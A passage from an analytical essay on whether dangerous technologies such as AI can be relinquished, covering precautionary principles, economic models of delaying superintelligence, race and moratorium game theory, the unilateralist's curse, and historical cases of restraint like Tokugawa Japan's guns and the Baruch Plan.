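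Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tested the dilemma against some forty years of experience and found that it was real but could often be overcome. Rich democracies cut many kinds of pollution because the harm came through familiar materials, even when the technology was new. They made aviation and nuclear power fairly safe by building in several layers of protection. Risky research was comparatively easy to control because scientists form small networks and depend on public money. These countries struggled when the harm worked in a previously unknown way, as when refrigerants damaged the ozone layer, or depended on how people chose to use an invention.

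Parson's last difficult group is loosely defined technologies, including nanotechnology and AI. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule that targets the name restricts harmless work and misses dangerous work, which is a practical argument against broad relinquishment. This problem also suggests that limits on pathogens will be easier to design than limits on AI, because people already understand how a pathogen does harm.

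Early estimates of danger may tend to be too low. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits are usually foreseen, immediate and private, while its harms are unforeseen, delayed and spread across society. The people who stand to gain therefore have better evidence and a stronger motive to argue. He cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found that when evidence about a fishery is uncertain, political pressure leads to catching more fish. But early estimates can also be too high, as with gray goo, which caused alarm decades before any machine that could justify it.

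Parson concluded that when the stakes are high, governments should be willing to control too much too early, and even to restrict some research. His example was gene-editing kits, already on sale for about $200. He thought that once thousands of hobbyists have such tools, governments that didn't intervene earlier can only hope for the best. He wanted controls to be easy to loosen or tighten as knowledge improved, and he wanted technical bodies to have more of the authority to adjust them. He admitted that this would take some power away from democratic institutions.

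### Precautionary and proactionary principles

Parson's advice is a form of the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong version, which came from a 1998 meeting of scientists and campaigners at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. It would have required Drexler to show that assemblers were safe, rather than Joy to show that they were dangerous.

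The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thought that hardly anybody could object to the weak version, but that the strong version forbids everything, including precautions, because those carry risks too. In his view, the strong version seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Nuclear power is a good example. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people at the time and will cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed some 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A country that gave up nuclear power as a precaution and burned coal instead would probably have chosen the greater danger. (The comparison leaves out nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons, which Parson considers the most serious unresolved risks.)

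Sunstein kept a limited form of precaution, an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases in which the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Under this principle, regulators should lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while still considering the cost. This seems well suited to Joy's problem, because nobody in 2000 could give a credible value for $p$.

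Choosing the option with the least bad worst case doesn't settle whether to ban a technology if the ban might fail, because extinction is then the worst outcome with or without the ban. The principle clearly favours relinquishment only when the ban would reliably hold and giving up the technology would not expose people to another catastrophe. Otherwise the decision still depends on probabilities that nobody could assign.

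In 2004 Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. It is based on the value of people's freedom to innovate, so anyone proposing a restriction should consider the harm it would do and the opportunities it would close off. He argued that restrictions should be proportionate to the probable harm and based on science instead of popular fear. The two principles can lead to different decisions on the same evidence because their defaults differ. When the evidence is poor, work would stop under the strong precautionary principle but continue under the proactionary principle.

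The better default depends on which mistakes people can undo. Because governments can lift a mistaken ban but nobody can reverse human extinction, this favours precaution for the few technologies that might kill everyone, and More's principle for nearly all others. However, delay also does permanent harm to people who die waiting for a cure. Three models are meant to weigh these deaths and other lost benefits against the chance of extinction.

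### Models of delay

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counts everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support $10^{23}$ biological people, and far more minds running on computers powered by the stars. On the larger estimate, each century of delay in settling it loses about $10^{38}$ potential lives. Despite this loss, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by his reckoning cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

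On this view, even a very long moratorium is worthwhile if it makes survival more likely. But permanent relinquishment would waste nearly as much as extinction if it kept people from ever leaving Earth.

The economist Charles Jones left the distant future out. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), AI raises economic growth to a rate $g$ but brings a yearly risk $\delta$ of human extinction, and society chooses how many years to run it before stopping for good. Another year raises consumption by a fraction $g$ and puts everyone's lives at risk with probability $\delta$. If $v$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, society should continue as long as

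$$g > \delta v$$

If a technology brings growth of 10% a year and an existential risk of 1% a year, society should stop using it when $v$, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, reaches 10. Jones took $v$ to be about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money comes to matter less to them.

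If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period is about one in three. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society stops after about four and a half years, with a cumulative extinction risk of about 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society never starts the AI in either case, because $g/\delta$ is then 5, below $v$, which starts at 6. Small changes in the inputs can therefore change the result from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to relinquishing the AI completely.

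Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) bases its argument on such gains and counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

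More argued in 2000 that ageing and death amount to a "serial extinction" of humanity, and Bostrom's model quantifies this idea. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In the fuller model people die at a yearly rate $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a proportional rate $\lambda$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the danger by more than it costs in deaths. Setting the two equal gives the risk at which to launch:

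$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda}$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $P^*$ is about 19%. In the model, launching a system with that chance of killing everyone is therefore better than waiting longer, which would lose existing people more expected years of life than it saved. The following delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
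|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is fast, people soon have a safe enough system, and if it makes no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the danger. Some of these results change greatly when future years are valued less, at a discount rate of 3%. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. With no progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

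Bostrom also considered when a pause would do the most good. He assumed that safety research would speed up once researchers had a real system to study, and then run into diminishing returns. In eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause after the system was built ranged from nothing to 1.3 years. In one of them, if the system would ordinarily be five years away, the best policy is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on people being able to hold and study such a system safely before they deploy it. If the danger begins when somebody builds the system, as Joy thought it would with intelligent robots, a pause at that stage comes too late.

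How much people lose by waiting also depends on medicine. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old's without superintelligence. Ordinary research on ageing would therefore reduce the harm of delaying AI, which is an argument for that research that neither side has made much of.

### Replies to Bostrom

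The conclusions depend heavily on leaving out future generations. A commenter on the paper's online version objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a generation with 40 years left were offered a one-in-twenty chance of 1,400 years, and death otherwise. Its expected lifespan would rise to 70 years, so by this reasoning it should accept. If several generations in a row had done so, humanity would almost certainly have died out.

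Bostrom replied that counting only existing people might be one component of a more plausible ethical view, but that he did not endorse it as a complete one. He also thought that governments in practice come closer to serving current citizens than to serving all possible future people. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The survey may describe how people think, but it does little to show that future people don't matter.

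Haggstrom argued in *Full speed ahead!* that most people alive today would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offered no survey, but Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making extra years less valuable as a life gets longer, using an estimate from health economics. Even with this mild adjustment, a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times a 40-year one before discounting, instead of 35 times, so a person should still accept up to a 93% risk of death to get it. If people valued the longer life at only twice the shorter one, the limit would fall to 50%. Nobody has lived that long, so there is little evidence for choosing between these figures.

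Haggstrom's other complaint was that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thought developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before building superintelligence. A patient can refuse surgery, but a few companies or governments would make this decision for everybody. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that analysing a choice does not settle who should make it. That is fair, but the surgery comparison is still appealing partly because a patient can say no. By Bostrom's account, the old and the sick should also prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so even a perfectly informed public would not agree on a date.

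In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who valued their own survival should accept even higher risks. He worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because a safer system would tempt such people to launch earlier.

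Bostrom listed many ways a pause could do harm, and he did not claim that his models settle policy. A pause that comes too early might discredit later ones, and a temporary halt might become permanent. He found it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimated any current lead at a few months.

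## If one developer stops, will another build it anyway?

A common objection to relinquishment is that if one developer stops, another will build the technology anyway. This can mean that the technology is inevitable whatever anyone decides, or that developers are competing and one who stops only lets a rival get ahead. Max More's reply to Joy for Extropy Institute made both claims. He argued that partial relinquishment disarms responsible people, and he also wrote that "we cannot prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence". The distinction matters because an agreement among rivals can end the competition only if the technology is not inevitable.

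### Is every possible technology bound to arrive?

Kurzweil thought the trend towards smaller parts made nanotechnology inevitable. He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological change has been speeding up exponentially since technology began. He expected the 21st century to bring as much progress as 20,000 years at a constant pace. But a trend towards smaller parts does not determine which small things people will make. Kurzweil's own proposal depends on this, since asking engineers to forgo free-roaming replicators would be pointless if the replicators were inevitable too.

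*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices, so if factories can make everything that free replicators could make, people could have the full manufacturing capability without ever building a free replicator.

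Bostrom argues that general progress eventually makes even a neglected technology easy to develop. Suppose a project would take 10,000 people today and the effort needed halves every five years. In 50 years it would take about ten people. A ban that at first had to stop only large programmes would by then have to stop small teams too.

He named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued. If fine-grained relinquishment permanently prevented the development of a whole capability, that would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore cannot be evidence against relinquishment, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that such restraint eventually fails.

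The conjecture also has no timescale. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would build a technology despite a ban, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The technology would be practically inevitable, but the ban would still delay it by about a century on average, which might be long enough to develop a defence. Bostrom notes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

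Kurzweil's claim is close to technological determinism, the belief that technology determines what happens to society, so people can predict the future by looking at technology alone. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had made the same mistake as the enthusiasts he was warning. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) argues that technological and social systems shape each other. In their view, Joy found nothing that could slow or stop technology because he had left out governments, courts, markets and protest movements.

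*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) uses nuclear power as its main example of a technology that only seemed unstoppable. In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running. Unforeseen technical problems, protests, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers had held the industry back. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced hundreds of millions in costs when the corn contaminated other crops.

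These examples are good evidence that society can slow a technology and change its direction, and states have sometimes given one up altogether. They are weaker evidence that society can stop a technology Joy feared. Protesters and customers could influence nuclear power and modified food because companies wanted to sell the products openly, whereas a secret weapons laboratory has no customers to lose. Slowing most developers wouldn't be enough if one replicator could cause a catastrophe. Brown and Duguid also made some poor forecasts. They thought that robots' inability to learn "in any significant way" would keep common sense beyond them for a long time, and machine learning has since made that judgement look badly dated.

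Social forces can also speed a technology up. Brown and Duguid mention that many countries adopted nuclear power primarily because others had. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives a more serious example, the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The letter helped lead to the project, which set out to beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The belief that a rival might be building a bomb was enough to motivate the Americans, whether or not they thought the bomb was inevitable.

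### A game between two states

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when this kind of fear defeats a halt. Two states each choose whether to build a technology or halt. If the technology works safely, it is worth $V = 10$ to the state that builds it first and nothing to the other. If it causes a catastrophe, each state loses $D = 90$. The chance of catastrophe, $p$, is the same whoever builds, and if both states build, each is equally likely to be first.

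| What the two states do | Average payoff to one state | p = 3% | p = 7% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the other halts | 10(1 − p) − 90p | 7 | 3 | −5 |
| Both build | 5(1 − p) − 90p | 2.15 | −1.65 | −9.25 |
| It halts and the other builds | −90p | −2.7 | −6.3 | −13.5 |

Racing is better than a joint halt when $5(1-p) > 90p$, which means $p$ is below about 5.3%. Neither state would then want a treaty, but countries outside the race would, because they would share the risk of catastrophe without any chance of the prize.

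When $p$ is between 5.3% and 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would prefer a joint halt to a race, but each does better by building, whatever the other does. A promise to halt is therefore not enough, but good monitoring might be. At $p$ = 7%, a state that breaks the halt unnoticed gains 3 on average. If the other state notices early enough to race on equal terms, the violator loses 1.65 on average. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection exceeds about 65%, even without further punishment.

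When the risk is above 10%, neither state gains by breaking a joint halt, even in secret. But each still builds if it expects the other to, because halting alone would give up its chance at the prize without making anyone safer. Joint halting and joint building are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. At a risk of 11%, a state should halt only if it is at least 82% confident that the other will. The required confidence falls to 46% at a risk of 15% and to 29% at a risk of 20%. A state that misjudges its rival can do badly, as the Soviet Union's secret violation of the biological weapons treaty suggests.

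So far both states have agreed about the danger. Suppose instead that the first puts the risk at 15% and the second at 7%. The second state will build whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will build too, although it expects to lose 9.25 on average. If evidence convinced the second state that the risk was above 10%, a voluntary halt would become possible. Without such evidence, both would still benefit from a treaty with good monitoring. But if the second state put the risk at 3%, it would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty.

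If the two states divided the prize in advance, so that each was sure to receive 5 from a safe technology whoever built it, neither would have a reason to get there first. Both would want someone to build it if the risk were below 5.3%, and nobody to build it if the risk were higher. But the winner of a race for a decisive technology may be able to ignore any promise to share it.

The result most favourable to racing, that a state should always build if its rival does, assumes that a second builder adds no danger. But racing developers may skip precautions. If a race raised the risk from 15% to more than about 19.5%, a state would do better to halt even while its rival carried on.

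### When skipping precautions wins the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this extra danger as a competition between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

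Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. In return, it accepts an extra risk $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety, while safety is higher when capability matters more than risk-taking. The following figures for the chance of disaster come from the paper's formulas with $\mu = 2$.

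| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes these races more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, $e$, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it runs a 70% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut precautions and strong ones do not need to. In this case, extra teams can make the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. However, if both enmity and the importance of capability are low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team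 know only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, and they note that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build. Their finding about information concerns the teams' capabilities. It gives no reason to keep people ignorant of the danger, because the model assumes that every team already knows exactly how much danger each skipped precaution brings. The model also shows little about the effect of knowing a rival's intentions, because every team in it is racing and none can halt. In 1939, better information about Germany's plans might have weakened the case for the United States to race.

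The results depend heavily on the assumption that teams agree about the danger. The two teams with full enmity who know neither team's capability run no risk when both judge the danger correctly. If both believed that skipping precautions was only half as dangerous as it really is, the same reasoning would lead them to take no precautions, and disaster would be certain. If only one team made this mistake and the other knew it, the mistaken team would choose a safety level of about 0.53, and the careful team would cut its own from 1 to about 0.84 to compete. The chance of disaster would be about 36%, including some risk from the careful team.

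### Can a moratorium serve a state's own interests?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) adds the choice to pause. It responds to the common claim that a moratorium can't work because each state would gain by defecting. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

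Two states each choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause, with no risk. The prize for a safe win is 1. The loser gets $1 - W$ if the winner's system is safe, so $W = 1$ means that the winner takes everything. Losing control of a superintelligence harms both states by $C$, which can be far greater than the prize. A state is more likely to win if it races while the other pauses, and a more capable state starts with an advantage.

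With evenly matched states and the settings for a sharply contested, winner-takes-all race, the formulas give two thresholds for $C$. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the states face the same problem of trust as in the simpler game. Above 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. Reducing $W$ to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

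The pattern changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Both still race if the cost is below about 1.35. Between 1.35 and about 3.6, the leader pauses but the weaker state races, because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear lead can therefore make a pause more secure than parity would, but only if the weaker state also fears the technology enough.

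In the simpler game above, the catastrophe was nine times as bad as the prize was good, which corresponds to $C = 9$. At a risk of 15%, a state in that game should build if its rival does, but in this model it should pause, because pausing lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. Whether "they will build it anyway" is a good reason to continue therefore depends partly on whether a cautious developer could still finish first.

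The model's "moratorium" is quite different from relinquishment, because even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence and collects the prize. If neither state ever got the prize under a halt, and a state that broke the halt was sure to win, the halt would be stable only for $C$ above about 5.7, compared with 1.6 for a pause. The paper makes a better case for slow, careful development than for giving up superintelligence.

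Roussel and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours pausing, but their formulas do not quite support this. One of the two states always wins, so superintelligence never proves impossible. The variable they call technological uncertainty makes the winner harder to predict and reduces the advantage of skipping precautions. Doubling it lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, but this shows only that states have less reason to race when racing has less effect on who wins.

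The model's most fragile assumption is that both states accept the 15% risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues based that estimate on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while median forecasts of extinction were often around 5%. If one of two evenly matched states puts the risk at 5% but expects the same advantage from racing, it will break a joint pause unless $C$ is above about 6.8. At $C = 5$, it races, and the state that puts the risk at 15% then races too. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, although disagreement about the risk is one of the main obstacles to an actual moratorium.

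They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised that frontier AI might bring catastrophic risks. Several governments then set up institutes to study AI safety. This is good evidence of growing concern, but $C$ is the cost of catastrophe relative to the prize, so it may not have risen at all if governments have also come to expect more from superintelligence. They also cite the Biden administration's order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

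### The most optimistic developer decides

A halt can fail even without competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each relies on personal judgement, at least one of them will act in more cases than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits or underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

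Suppose a technology carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and every developer would build it only if they believed the risk was below 10%. Nobody knows the true figure, so each developer makes an independent estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A single developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to build.

| Developers able to build | Chance that at least one does |
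|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If small groups became able to build such technologies, as Joy expected, the world would move down the table even if none of the groups were malicious. The effect is weaker if developers share the same evidence, because their mistakes then tend to coincide. It's also weaker if they learn from each other's restraint, as *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* points out. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five developers independently judges it correctly 84% of the time. If four have rejected it and one favours it, the chance that it is good is less than 1%. The fifth developer should therefore hold back, provided the others rejected the project as too dangerous. They might instead have lacked the money to build it, or be building it in secret.

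Under the principle of conformity, developers should give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without permission have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, but a weaker one for technologies that might kill everyone, because every mistake in the historical record is one that humanity survived.

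The effect of conformity also depends on how the group makes decisions. If every state had to agree before a moratorium could end, the most pessimistic state would decide when it ended, and a halt meant to last until the technology was safe might continue long afterwards. A majority vote would prevent either the most pessimistic or the most optimistic member from deciding for the group, but an outvoted developer would still be able to build the technology.

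## Which technologies have been abandoned or held back?

Two collections of cases suggest that people have chosen to leave many valuable technologies alone, which would mean that rivals do not always build whatever promises an advantage. However, people held back for various reasons, and most of the cases are not relinquishment in the strict sense, which requires that danger was the reason.

In his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas described his collection of cases of technological restraint, which he defined as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. In online comments, he put the number of candidate cases at about 160, and gave each a subjective rating for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AGI. He included delays and technologies that people dropped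 after developing them, and warned that many cases needed much more investigation.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished studies and eleven plausible cases the group had not investigated, including nanotechnology, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

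Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but had advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. One of her examples is vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

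### Why people held back

The table sorts some of these cases by their main motive.

| Main motive | Cases | Relinquishment in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Nuclear power in Italy and Germany; experiments in geoengineering; American missiles with nuclear ramjet engines | Yes |
| Cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Only so far as danger also counted |
| Law | Weather control as a weapon, which treaties ended; mechanised sawmills in England | Only if the law exists because of the danger |
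| Culture | Early electric cars in the United States | No |
| Infighting | Delays to India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles | No |
| Doubt that it would work | AI during its "winters", when funders lost confidence in the field | No |

Investors avoided sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other delays had no clear motive. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She takes this as evidence that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

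Motives are often hard to establish. Project Excalibur was an American plan for a missile-defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas attributed its end to concern about risks and treaties. AI Impacts, which did not investigate the case, left it off its list of resisted temptations and put it among cases where people passed up a gain for some other reason.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

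Jeffrey Heninger carried out the three finished studies, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). Of the technologies studied, geoengineering has the largest estimated value. Spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but no country has done it. The subject was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal wrote about it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Campaigners have still stopped small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though this is hard to show without experiments.

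Italy banned nuclear power, Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, and, by Korzekwa's account, American safety rules made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. When countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

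In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Korzekwa blamed the incentives of the ethics boards that review trials. A board takes the blame if a trial it approved goes badly, but it gets little credit if the trial goes well and no blame for deaths that a rejected trial would have prevented.

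These cases are good evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades without a global treaty. Korzekwa's main doubt was whether anyone could have collected the full value. A power company can't charge for the deaths that cleaner air prevents, and an earlier vaccine might not have sold many more doses. He thought the money anyone stood to make might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The cases also don't make restraint look wise. Korzekwa considered public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and the strictest ethics boards probably led to more deaths during the pandemic.

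### Did Japan give up the gun?

Writers on disarmament also cite a much older example, Tokugawa Japan, which Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Watt's (1979) review of the book, *A Giant Step Back*, Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a civil war. Japanese smiths copied them so quickly that one army took 10,000 gunners into a battle in 1575. From 1603 the country went back to the sword, spear and bow. Samurai had spent their lives mastering these weapons and resented peasants who could kill them after a little training with a gun. The government made gun-making a monopoly and allowed very little production. Japan rearmed only after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

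Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology. Kirkus Reviews called it the only time in history that anyone had successfully turned back the clock. A text from the Nippon Foundation quotes Perrin recommending Japan's experiment as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

Historians of Japan have mostly rejected the story. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) used their archival work to show that all classes kept owning guns. Peasants needed them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, compared with 200 for its warriors. In the main parts of another domain, Kumamoto, the number that peasants owned rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. After a peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back. So the "250-year Tokugawa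 Shogunate firearms ban" in Maas's essay never existed in that form.

The Japanese kept their guns but largely gave up one use of them, shooting each other. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other. In 1610 the shogunate, Japan's military government, threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Villages kept track of their guns and decided whom to trust with one. In one recorded case, a village refused to let a man keep his gun because it considered him selfish.

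Historians disagree about why guns disappeared from warfare. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a newsletter essay that retells Perrin's story, quotes two of his critics, Peter Lorge, who argued that peace had made guns irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who argued that they "went out of style because war ended". It also quotes Alexander Astroth, who argued that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation. In 1607 the shogunate ordered gunmakers to move to one town, Nagahama, and clear every order with the government, and it paid them even when they made nothing. But gun production peaked in the middle of the century and collapsed only later, so the controls either were evaded or took a long time to work.

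Both explanations are probably partly right. Peace removed the need for guns in battle, and the controls made it harder for any lord to prepare for another war. On either explanation, the case is weak evidence for relinquishment. The shogunate wanted to protect its own power, and the samurai wanted to protect their status. Watt doubted that events in a closed, feudal country during a long peace could prove Perrin's point. The peace also lasted because one government ruled every lord who might have started an arms race. When a threat came from abroad, where that government had no control, Japan rearmed.

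### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, no government had authority over both the United States and the Soviet Union, so people who wanted the two countries to forgo the atomic bomb proposed creating an authority for that purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a committee wrote for the US State Department, recommended an international organisation that would control the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Any national uranium plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

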